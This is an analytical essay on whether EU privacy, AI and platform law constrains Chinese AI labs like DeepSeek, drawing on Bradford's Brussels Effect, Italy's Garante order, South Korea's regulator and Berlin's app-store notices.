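# Whether EU rules constrain Chinese AI labs such as DeepSeek

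## The Brussels Effect, China's rival model and the Chinese labs

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what companies may do with personal data. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for companies that develop or use AI. Both laws apply to companies outside the EU that serve people inside it, so they formally cover the Chinese developers whose models have spread around the world since early 2025. The best known of these is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup whose app topped the American charts after it released its R1 model in January 2025. Its Chinese rivals include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

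Whether a law applies to a company, whether anyone enforces it and whether the company then behaves differently are separate questions. DeepSeek disputed the first, telling Italy's regulator that EU law did not apply to it at all. The word "constrain" also covers three different results. EU authorities may protect Europeans from a product, for instance by getting an app removed from app stores, without changing what the lab does. The lab may change the product only in Europe, for instance by adding a new privacy notice or an age check. Or it may change its conduct everywhere, so that a user in Jakarta benefits from an EU rule. A very effective ban can make a worldwide change less likely, because a lab that has lost the European market altogether has no commercial reason left to follow European rules anywhere.

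### How Chinese models reach Europeans

The simplest way to use a Chinese lab's model is through the lab's own app or website, where the lab runs the model and receives whatever the user types. Software developers can also pay for access over the internet and build the model into their own products. The text still goes to the lab's servers, though the person typing it may never have heard of the lab. If the lab publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), anybody can download them and run the model on their own machines without sending the lab any data. Ben Brooks, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, pointed out that people who do this with DeepSeek's R1 can also modify it, and even undo its censorship (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

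Many Europeans will use the downloaded version through another company's service. Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly added R1 to their cloud services, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, so a business in Lyon can rent a Chinese model from an American company without dealing with China. The French developer Mistral praised R1 in the press release for one of its own models, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai recommends open weights to Europe as the cheapest way to gain some independence, and adds that most of them come from China.

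EU regulators' leverage over a lab depends on its offices and revenue in Europe. The GDPR requires most foreign companies that serve Europeans without an establishment in the EU (a subsidiary or branch through which they really operate) to appoint a representative there as a contact for regulators and users. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did so only in late May 2025, about four months after its model became famous. Having a representative gives regulators a contact, but no offices or revenue to act against. Alibaba sells Europeans much more than AI, and a serious dispute with European authorities would hurt both its AliExpress marketplace and its cloud business. Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are startups that sell little besides models, so regulators have no comparable side business to target.

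### What the Brussels Effect requires

The hope that EU rules might change how a lab operates worldwide owes a lot to Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set rules for much of world commerce without treaties or other governments' cooperation, and she expanded the argument into a book of the same name in 2020. A foreign company adapts to EU rules so it can sell there, then applies them everywhere because one way of working costs less than two. The company would often prefer a laxer rule, but it chooses to comply because staying out of Europe would cost it more.

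Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels Effect: companies change what they do while the law in their own country stays the same. In the de jure version, foreign governments copy the EU's rules into their own law. Exporters that already comply sometimes lobby for this so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs. Bradford (2021) explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* that governments also sometimes find EU statutes convenient to copy, since they are detailed and exist in many languages. For the de facto effect to reach a Chinese lab, its managers would have to decide that a European rule is worth following in China too, whereas the de jure effect would depend on Beijing. Bradford observed in 2021 that China was copying the EU as it built its own regulatory apparatus, so a Chinese lab may well end up obeying rules that originated in the EU, but European regulators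 would have no say in how Beijing enforced them.

The de facto effect needs five conditions, and all of them have to hold.

Market size comes first, and what counts is the company's sales in Europe relative to its sales at home and elsewhere. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Korean and Japanese manufacturers, with a strong presence in Europe, adapted to it. American ones sold almost no cars there and hardly noticed. On services the EU looks formidable: it takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*. Many of the American tech giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue in the EU, a figure Bradford used in a debate that the Carnegie Endowment published as Barkin and Bradford (2026), in *Can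 Europe Compete with the United States and China?*

A Chinese lab would have to earn similar revenue in Europe, or at least hope to, before it had a commercial reason to comply. DeepSeek doesn't appear to be in that position. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that puts its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 11 to 18% in parts of Africa. Its share in the West has stayed low, which they attribute to friction with regulators. If they are right, enforcement is self-defeating to some extent, because it shrinks the commercial stake that would give the lab a reason to comply. In any case, free downloads bring the lab no direct revenue to lose.

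Regulatory capacity means expertise, money and the power to punish, above all by shutting a company out of the market. Bradford herself has doubts about Europe's capacity. In *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford (2025) said that when the GDPR took effect, the Irish authority in charge of most of the American tech giants had a budget of $9 million, which those companies made every ten minutes. To constrain a Chinese lab, an authority would have to be able to punish it, either directly or through an intermediary willing to act, such as an app store or a cloud host.

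The EU must also want the strictest standard in the field, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually satisfies the looser ones as well. This is straightforward with American companies and privacy. Chinese labs, however, already face strict rules of another kind. A 2023 law requires the output of generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values", as ChinaFile reports. A European rule can change what such a lab does only where it requires more than Beijing does and the lab can obey both. According to Bradford's 2014 article, when two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a company that cannot separate its markets may end up following the stricter rule on each. A Chinese lab could, for example, censor a model to comply with Chinese law and also document it to comply with EU law.

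The targets of regulation must also be unable to move away. Investors can move money abroad to avoid a tax, but people do not emigrate to get a chatbot, so the app and the website easily meet this condition. The condition is harder to apply to downloads. Bradford's argument works because a company that refuses to comply loses its European customers, but a lab that releases open weights can leave Europe and Europeans can keep using its product. The condition would constrain the lab only if it wanted something from them after the download, such as paid subscriptions or a good reputation.

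Bradford says that the most important part of the theory is non-divisibility, meaning that the company cannot cheaply split its product or conduct by region. The reason can be scale, law or technology. Scale led Dow to bring all its chemical production into line with an EU regulation, wherever it sold the chemicals. Law was the reason when the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which stopped a merger of two American companies that Washington had cleared. Technology was the reason in a recent AI case. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals have no access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

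When a company can easily split its product by region, it complies with EU rules only in Europe. Bradford's example is DVDs with region codes. A chat service is about as easy to split, since the lab can hide an app in one country or show Europeans a different privacy notice. The model itself is harder to split, because training a large model twice is expensive and the lab publishes one set of weights for the whole world. If Bradford's logic carries over to AI, EU rules about training should have more effect outside Europe than EU rules about the chat service, provided the lab cares about Europe.

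That proviso is important, and the theory's proponents have mostly had other companies in mind. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), who applied the theory to the draft AI Act, thought a de facto effect particularly likely among large US tech companies. Bradford said in 2021 that where China and Europe lack common ground, including on digital regulation, markets may split and the EU will have no regulatory influence over Chinese companies. Christakis and Raj conclude from the DeepSeek episode that the assumptions behind the Brussels Effect are inadequate. It seems fairer to say that DeepSeek fails several of Bradford's conditions, as she had more or less said such companies would.

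### China's rival model

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford compared the EU's regulatory power with two other kinds. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay from the book, describes the American model as market-driven. It is based on trust in companies, free speech and innovation, with the government kept out. The European model is rights-driven and starts from fundamental rights and a fair marketplace. China's is state-driven. Beijing wants technological supremacy and also wants to use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, often with the tech companies' help. Bradford also saw China's use of antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent as the state tightening its control.

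The United States gains influence abroad through its companies' products, the EU through its laws, and China through the infrastructure it builds. Along what China calls the Digital Silk Road, Chinese firms build 5G networks and data centres and sell surveillance systems across Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe. The equipment works with later Chinese equipment and Chinese vendors typically maintain it, so a government that buys once tends to buy again, and Chinese technical standards become the default. Price also helps Chinese firms win contracts. Bradford gives the example of Pakistan, which picked Huawei for its 5G network without a competitive tender and in return got a nearly interest-free loan of $124.7 million from China's Export-Import Bank.

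Downloadable models fit this picture only in part. Like the networks, they are good and cheap, and they get people used to Chinese technology. But unlike customers who depend on Huawei, people who download a model can keep it running without Chinese technicians and remove its censorship.

Bradford's later remarks on AI are more about China's industry as a whole than about DeepSeek. In *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, she wrote that the Brussels Effect could at least partly hold for AI. She was referring to American companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the EU's voluntary code for AI models, while Meta was resisting. She cited China as proof that binding rules need not stop innovation, since Beijing imposes them on its own developers. In the keynote that October, she said that the Brussels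 Effect doesn't resonate in the authoritarian world, and that China had shown other governments they could have a thriving tech industry without freedom. In an undated interview with Sogeti, a technology consultancy, she said Europe's regulatory influence had already peaked and noted China's gains worldwide with open-source AI.

A serious objection to the three models is that governments don't stick to them. The US government now subsidises chip factories, takes stakes in companies and decides which foreigners may use an American AI model. The EU has an industrial policy and is loosening its digital rules. China requires developers to respect intellectual property in their training data, which resembles the European approach. If every government mixes the models, the labels explain little. Bradford concedes much of this. She told Sogeti that "everyone is playing Beijing's game now," and in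 Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), she allowed that the American model had never existed in a pure form.

Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, defends the framing by arguing that everyone else still follows these three powers' lead. A point Bradford made in passing in the keynote is probably the better reply. Tech companies in democracies take their governments to independent courts, and those in China don't. That difference remains even when governments borrow each other's policies, and it matters a great deal to a lab regulated in both Rome and Beijing.

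### Beijing's own controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other firms about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some unreleased ones. According to AsiaOne, the talks covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI startups. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, more advanced ones would require security reviews, and the most sensitive models would be either withheld from public release or limited to domestic use.

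When the story appeared, officials were still discussing the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. The talks did not immediately stop large releases, since Moonshot released its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 that same month. But if Beijing does impose the limits, Europeans could lose access to the strongest Chinese models without any European authority acting, and it would be a mistake to attribute the loss to EU law.

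The other case concerns data. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly passing their customers' requests to its Claude models to harvest the answers. It counted roughly 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million from Alibaba, about 23 million from Moonshot and just over 12 million from DeepSeek. The accusation alerted the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, that Chinese users' data might have ended up with an American company. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the regulator summoned all seven labs, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, and questioned staff at both. European authorities have much the same worry about DeepSeek sending users' data to China. But the Chinese regulator licenses AI services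 in the labs' home market and can order a product withdrawn without going to court. As of 22 September the investigation was open and the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

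## Italy's order against DeepSeek and how the company responded

### How the GDPR reaches a company with no office in the EU

The GDPR can apply to a company that has no office or server in the EU. Article 3(2)(a) covers any foreign company that handles personal data in the course of offering goods or services to people in the EU, regardless of their citizenship or whether they pay. Article 3(2)(b) covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour there, but Italy relied only on Article 3(2)(a).

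Under recital 23 of the law's preamble, a company isn't "offering" goods or services to people in the EU just because they can open its website. The company must intend to serve them, and signs of this include taking orders in a member state's language or currency, or mentioning customers there. The evidence on DeepSeek was mixed. Its privacy policy was only in English, but Italians could get its app from their local app stores, and Christakis and Raj mention Greek-language interfaces.

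Article 27 of the GDPR sets out the duty to appoint an EU representative. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* explains that the representative deals with regulators and users alongside the company or in its place, and that regulators can demand information from the representative. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, warned the public about DeepSeek in *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025). It thought that without a representative, Europeans would find it difficult or even impossible to exercise their rights.

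Large American tech companies with a European headquarters answer mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it is located, usually Ireland. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can pursue it separately. Each can order the company to limit or stop its processing of personal data. If the company ignores the order, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is half that. Collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou would be harder than imposing it.

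### Three days in January 2025

In late January 2025 Altroconsumo, one of Italy's main consumer organisations, complained about DeepSeek to the Garante, the country's data protection authority, according to the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January the Garante wrote to Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, the two companies that run the service. According to the Garante's announcement, *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from what sources, why and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked what data they used to train the model, and gave them 20 days to reply.

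DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked. A notice on it warned that new registrations might be slow because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but said registered users could log in as normal. The Garante issued its order, the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the same day, and concluded in it that the companies "unquestionably" offered their service to people in Italy.

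The Garante's view that the GDPR applies to DeepSeek seems right, though its order gives little argument for it. The Garante did not go through the signs listed in recital 23, and a working website is not enough under that recital. The better evidence was that DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian stores before the company withdrew it, and that some Italians already had accounts. According to Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, every data protection authority that considered DeepSeek's position rejected it.

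Most of the breaches the Garante found concerned the privacy policy. It was not in Italian and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data, which also made it hard for users to exercise their rights. DeepSeek had not appointed a representative, and its evasive reply breached a separate duty to cooperate with regulators. The Garante also held that storing the data in China violated Article 32, the GDPR's rule on security. It did not explain what was insecure about the storage, though that same month the security firm Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

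### What the order stopped

The order bars the two companies from processing the personal data of anyone in Italy through the DeepSeek service. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so in practice the order bans the app and the website. The order does not affect downloaded copies of the model, which send DeepSeek no data. The Garante called the limitation "definitive", but it acted urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved the right to take further measures. D'Ottavio interprets the order as lasting until DeepSeek has fixed the problems.

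According to the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the authority turned to the Italian embassy in Beijing for help delivering the order. The embassy sent it to China's foreign ministry and warned that it could not guarantee cooperation from the Chinese side. The Garante inferred from DeepSeek's conduct that the order had arrived. The company contacted the authority, removed the app from the Italian stores and maintained that blocking access from Italy was technically impossible.

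The Garante counts the app's removal as partial compliance, which is generous because the app was already gone when the Garante issued its order. The claim that blocking Italian users is impossible is also hard to believe. Websites routinely block visitors by country, and OpenAI did so in Italy in 2023. Determined users could get around a block by disguising their location, but it would stop most people.

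The order appears to be still in force in late 2026. Christakis and Raj found it in force in January. In July, the press summary of the Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), listed the order among its main acts of 2025 and mentioned neither a withdrawal nor a fine.

Other European authorities reacted within days, mostly with questions and warnings. Ireland and Croatia asked DeepSeek for information, and France announced that it would. The Dutch and Polish authorities looked into the storage of user data in China, the Lithuanian authority advised caution, and consumer groups filed complaints in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. In February, eight German state authorities opened a joint procedure over DeepSeek's lack of a representative in the EU, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*. Berlin's authority later tried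 to have Apple and Google remove the app. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, widened its ChatGPT task force to cover other AI services. The Garante reports that the board is still discussing DeepSeek and that Greece, Austria and France have also opened investigations. Christakis and Raj record no other national ban on the service in the EU.

### What DeepSeek changed

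On 14 February 2025 DeepSeek published a new privacy policy with a supplement for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The supplement matched each purpose for which DeepSeek used data to a legal basis of the kind the GDPR recognises, and it set out users' rights in more detail. Two weeks earlier the company had told the Garante that the GDPR did not apply to it. *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the new terms also added location tracking and web scraping, along with a way to have inaccurate data removed from the model.

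DeepSeek took longer to appoint a representative. Greece's data protection authority had begun investigating the company on its own initiative by early February, and on 21 May it issued an interim ruling that required DeepSeek to appoint one. On 28 May the company told the authority that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the next day the authority closed its case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Greece*. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by enforcing duties that a company has either met or not met than by broadly investigating how it handles data. This is plausible, but this duty was also cheap to meet. DeepSeek only had to hire a firm that provides this service, and could go on handling Europeans' data as before.

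It is less clear when Europeans gained a way to keep their conversations out of the training data. Christakis and Raj, writing in January 2026, said that DeepSeek's policy of 22 December 2025 did not clearly offer Europeans this choice. Christakis's own article quotes a right to opt out in the current policy and points to a setting in the terms of use, so it is probably more reliable. He adds that regulators will struggle to check whether DeepSeek honours the choice. European regulators can't take sole credit for the opt-out, because the company had introduced one in South Korea in March 2025 at the prompting of the regulator there.

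DeepSeek still stores users' data in China. In its February policy, it told Europeans that its servers were there, and in its December policy it told users worldwide that it collects, processes and stores their data there directly. It has not offered Europeans the option of keeping their data elsewhere or explained when Chinese authorities might get access. Christakis finds that the company has taken no meaningful steps on this point. The Garante considered storage in China a breach in itself, while the Berlin case concerns whether sending data there breaks the GDPR's separate rules on transfers abroad.

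### The promises to Italy's competition authority

Another Italian regulator, the AGCM, obtained more from DeepSeek, though on a much smaller matter. The AGCM, which enforces both competition and consumer law, opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek allegedly failed to warn users clearly that its answers might be false. It relied on the Italian Consumer Code, whose rules on unfair commercial practices implement an EU directive. Before the case opened, DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice, according to *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, an account by the law-firm network GALA.

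DeepSeek offered commitments, which the AGCM accepted and made binding in a decision of 16 December 2025. The AGCM made no finding of infringement and imposed no fine. DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before people sign up. It also promised to invest in technology that reduces false answers, though the parties recognised that nobody can yet prevent them entirely. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) reports that the warnings were in place by 30 April 2026. It also covers similar commitments by the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot app Nova AI. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines.

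Rules that originate in EU law can therefore bind DeepSeek, and it has changed its product to follow them. The commitments also undermine its claim to the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, because a company with no such plans would not need to agree with an Italian regulator on what Italians should read before they register. DeepSeek now warns Italians in Italian about the reliability of its service, although another Italian authority forbids it to provide that service to them.

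The concession was small, however. Adding a line of Italian text takes almost no effort and affects only people who use the service in Italian. The promise to reduce false answers could benefit users everywhere, since DeepSeek improves one model for all of them, but every AI developer is trying to reduce false answers anyway.

### Why South Korea got more

DeepSeek was about as badly prepared for South Korea as it was for Europe. It entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English, no local representative and no check on users' ages. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, wrote to the company within weeks and found that it had been sending data, including the text of users' prompts, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology and other companies without consent.

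This time DeepSeek conceded that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it suspended new downloads at the regulator's recommendation, though existing users kept access. It appointed a Korean representative by the end of that month. In March it added the training opt-out and submitted a policy in Korean. It also introduced an age check, and on 10 April it stopped sending new prompt data to Volcano Engine. In its old policy, DeepSeek had claimed the right to collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". It said it had drafted that wording before deciding what data it needed, and had never collected keystroke data. The regulator published its findings on 24 April, and downloads resumed four days later, about ten weeks after the suspension.

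Christakis and Raj offer three reasons why South Korea's regulator got so much more from DeepSeek than Italy's did. The Korean regulator had shown it would punish companies severely, even ordering one to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law requires foreign companies with a local business unit to use it as their representative, whereas the GDPR lets them hire an outside firm. South Korea may also have been a more important market for DeepSeek than any single European country.

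The legal difference explains the least, because DeepSeek had already appointed a representative when South Korea tightened its rule on representatives in April 2025. The rule also concerns companies with a business unit in the country, and there is no sign that DeepSeek had one. The commercial explanation is possible, but Christakis and Raj give no figures for what either market is worth to the company, and a single set of changes would have helped it in all the EU's member states.

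Their point about punishment is stronger, although the Korean regulator would also have had trouble collecting a fine from a company in China, and an order to destroy a model has little effect when anyone can download a copy. DeepSeek's potential gain from complying probably mattered as much. In South Korea, it got its app back by making the changes. In Germany, the app stayed in the stores while DeepSeek ignored the Berlin authority's demands, so it had very little to gain by obeying. In Italy, it had lost the app but kept the website.

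Christakis and Raj also consider a more sympathetic explanation, that DeepSeek was overstretched. It reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and it suddenly had to deal with regulators on several continents. This could well explain the hasty reply to Rome, and might even explain why DeepSeek did not appoint an EU representative until a month after the Korean case ended. But DeepSeek found a representative in Seoul in February, so it could have hired one in Vienna in March, and being overstretched in early 2025 does not explain why the Italian order was still in force a year later.

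The regulators' specific demands may matter more than any of this. In May 2025 DeepSeek did what Greece wanted within a week. That same month Berlin asked it to withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China or make the practice lawful, and DeepSeek did not satisfy the request. Both authorities were enforcing the same law, and Greece is a far smaller market than Germany. In Italy, DeepSeek satisfied the AGCM, which wanted better warnings, but not the Garante, which objected to storage in China. The Korean demands were much heavier than the Greek one, but DeepSeek could meet them without moving its servers. These cases suggest that it complies when a regulator gives it a definite list of tasks it can complete, and resists when compliance would mean rebuilding the service or leaving the market. However, the cases are few, and the threat of punishment may still have helped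 in Seoul.

OpenAI's experience in Italy also fits this explanation. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT over its privacy notices, its legal basis for training on personal data, inaccurate answers and the lack of age checks. It gave OpenAI twenty days to respond. The company improved its notices and let users opt out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. OpenAI did not have to move its servers out of the United States. But it was much richer than DeepSeek and had Microsoft's backing, so its readiness to cooperate doesn't prove that DeepSeek could have settled as easily.

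Christakis and Raj tell AI developers that early cooperation is the best strategy. It clearly was in South Korea, but the record of fines in Italy is less encouraging. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its early practices, and OpenAI appealed. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American chatbot company Character Technologies €158,000, partly for appointing its EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Garante had found DeepSeek in breach of the same duty eighteen months earlier, but so far it has not publicly announced a fine against the company.

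## Berlin's attempt to have Apple and Google remove the app

In June 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app from their stores. She considered fining DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have enforced the penalty in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. But people in Germany normally install the app from Apple's or Google's store, and both companies run those stores through Irish subsidiaries. They have money in Europe and can delist an app without its developer's help.

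Regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that a block would have been new. It would also have been incomplete, because delisting stops new installations but doesn't close DeepSeek's website or stop anyone from running the model on their own computer.

### How an Article 16 notice works

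Kamp used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 requires any service that stores content for others to let people report specific items as illegal. Anyone can send such a notice, and regulators use the same channel as the public. The DSA defines illegal content broadly enough to include information connected with an unlawful activity, such as the sale of a banned product or the provision of an unlawful service. Berlin relied on this breadth because it objected to what DeepSeek did with people's data, not to anything in the app's store listing.

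The notice must explain why the item is illegal and where to find it. The sender normally gives a name and an email address and states that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate. The platform must confirm receipt, consider the notice diligently and objectively, and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for these steps. If the platform removes the item, it must give its reasons to whoever posted it.

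A platform that refuses to remove an app may lose some legal protection. EU law generally protects platforms from liability for illegal material that others post, provided they don't know about it or remove it quickly once they do. A platform can be treated as knowing once it receives a notice, but only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Even then, a claimant would have to show that another law made the platform liable.

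In its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made that shield less reliable. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* argues that people can now credibly claim that the shield doesn't protect platforms against GDPR complaints. The ruling probably helps Berlin less than it might seem, because it was about personal data in an advertisement on a marketplace, whereas a DeepSeek user's prompts go from the phone to DeepSeek without passing through the app store.

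Apple and Google could therefore lawfully disagree with Berlin's notice and leave the app in their stores. In an article summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, Christakis objects to using notices in this way. He thinks they push Apple and Google into judging complex privacy disputes and could leave an app "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another. He proposes that regulators use their GDPR powers against companies that cooperate or have a presence in the EU. For uncooperative companies with no base there, he proposes a binding order to the platform under Article 9 of the DSA, which the platform could appeal.

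Article 9 only regulates orders that an authority already has the power to make. The GDPR lets data protection authorities give orders to controllers (companies that decide why and how to use personal data) and processors (contractors that handle data for them), but Apple and Google are neither when someone chats with DeepSeek. Berlin would probably have needed another legal basis for an order, and the lack of one may be why Kamp settled for a notice rather than a more straightforward order.

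### The refusals

Berlin had better evidence than Italy that the GDPR applied to DeepSeek, because the app had a German description in both Apple's and Google's app stores and worked in German.

On 6 May 2025 Kamp gave DeepSeek three options: withdraw the app from the German stores, stop the transfers to China, or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek refused. On 27 June Kamp sent notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland. She announced that she had coordinated closely with her counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and had informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

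Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not replied. Both had refused by the time the authority wrote its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. The report gives no reasons for the refusals, and neither company seems to have explained itself publicly. Whether or not they used it, the companies had a respectable legal defence. Specialists disagree about whether DeepSeek committed the breach Berlin alleged, so a platform could hardly be expected to recognise it without a detailed legal examination.

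Berlin planned to complain through the platforms' internal complaint systems, which Article 20 of the DSA requires them to run. If that failed, it might go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21, but such a body cannot impose a binding settlement. Apple and Google could refuse at both stages. Neither Berlin nor the companies appear to have announced an outcome.

Berlin could also complain to the DSA's enforcers that Apple and Google had mishandled its notices, but the German agency forwards complaints about companies based in Ireland to its Irish counterpart. It forwarded 237 in 2025, up from 83 the year before, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. The European Commission also supervises both app stores, because the DSA classes them as very large platforms. But the Commission would need to find fault with how Apple and Google had handled the notices, and refusing a request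 after considering it isn't in itself a breach.

### Does typing a prompt transfer data to China?

Berlin's legal claim is based on Article 46 of the GDPR. The EU has not formally recognised China as protecting personal data adequately, so a company that transfers data there generally needs safeguards, such as a contract with the recipient, and the people concerned must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Kamp said that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that German users' data was protected in China to the EU's standard, and that the Chinese authorities had extensive access to data held by Chinese companies.

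Christakis accepts that the worry is legitimate but thinks Berlin chose the wrong rule. The GDPR does not define "transfer", so the European Data Protection Board set out a test in its Guidelines 05/2021. All three parts have to be met:

1. The GDPR applies to a controller or processor (the exporter) for the processing in question.
2. The exporter discloses the data, or otherwise makes it available, to another controller or processor (the importer).
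3. The importer is outside the European Economic Area, even if the GDPR applies to it as well.

In Example 1 of the guidelines, a woman in Italy orders a dress from a website run by a company in Singapore with no presence in the EU. She enters her own name and address. The board concludes that this is not a transfer, because no controller or processor has exported the data.

Suppose a woman in Hamburg asks DeepSeek about her back pain. Her prompt goes straight to a server in China, so the recipient's location meets the requirement for a transfer. But she is a private person asking about her own health, not a controller or processor. DeepSeek is a controller, and the GDPR applies to it, but at this point it is only receiving the data. The test is not met, for the same reason as in the dress example.

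Berlin's best answer is that DeepSeek becomes an exporter if it passes the prompt to a separate Chinese company that runs servers or security for it, and that contractor becomes the importer. The guidelines apply the transfer rules to foreign controllers too, when the GDPR covers their processing. Berlin seems to have had this step in mind, at least in part. It mentioned "Chinese data processors" in its press release, and in the annual report it faulted DeepSeek for failing to prove that the data stayed protected when passed to them. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had made such a disclosure by sending prompts to Volcano Engine. DeepSeek's European privacy notice leaves open whether the flow of data is "direct provision" by the user or a transfer.

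Christakis is right about the prompt's journey from Hamburg to China, but his objection doesn't defeat Berlin's whole case. The weakness in that case is that Berlin has not publicly identified the processors or said what each receives. Its argument would also do little to address its concern about the Chinese authorities' access to the data. DeepSeek could end the transfers to contractors by bringing all the work in-house, and the authorities could still demand the data.

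Other GDPR duties apply whether or not there is a transfer. DeepSeek needs a legal basis for using the prompt and must limit what it uses the prompt for. It must tell the woman what happens to her data and respect her rights, including access and erasure. Article 32 also requires it to keep the data secure, taking account of the risks in China. The board adds in its guidelines that such risks could make processing in a foreign country unlawful even without a transfer. The Garante relied on Article 32 when it objected to storage in China, and that was the sounder rule to use.

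An app store could not easily have verified any of these breaches. DeepSeek's earlier failure to appoint an EU representative would have been easy to verify, but the company had appointed one a month before Berlin sent its notices.

### What TikTok's Irish office changed

The Irish Data Protection Commission leads on TikTok's case because the app, owned by China's ByteDance, has its European base in Ireland. In May 2025 the commission fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for failing to ensure adequate protection for data that staff in China could access remotely and €45 million was for not properly telling users about the transfers, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. The commission also gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

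There was no serious doubt that TikTok was transferring data to China. The data was stored elsewhere, but TikTok's Irish company let employees of other group companies in China read it. A Chinese company that opens a European office can thus bring itself under the transfer rules, while one whose European users send their data straight to China may avoid them. This gives Chinese labs a perverse incentive not to open an office in Europe.

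TikTok appealed, and its transfers continued. In November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended the ban, reasoning that the risk to users was limited and temporary while the harm to TikTok would be almost impossible to quantify. RTÉ reported on 30 April 2026 that the Supreme Court had kept the suspension in place until the High Court decided the appeal.

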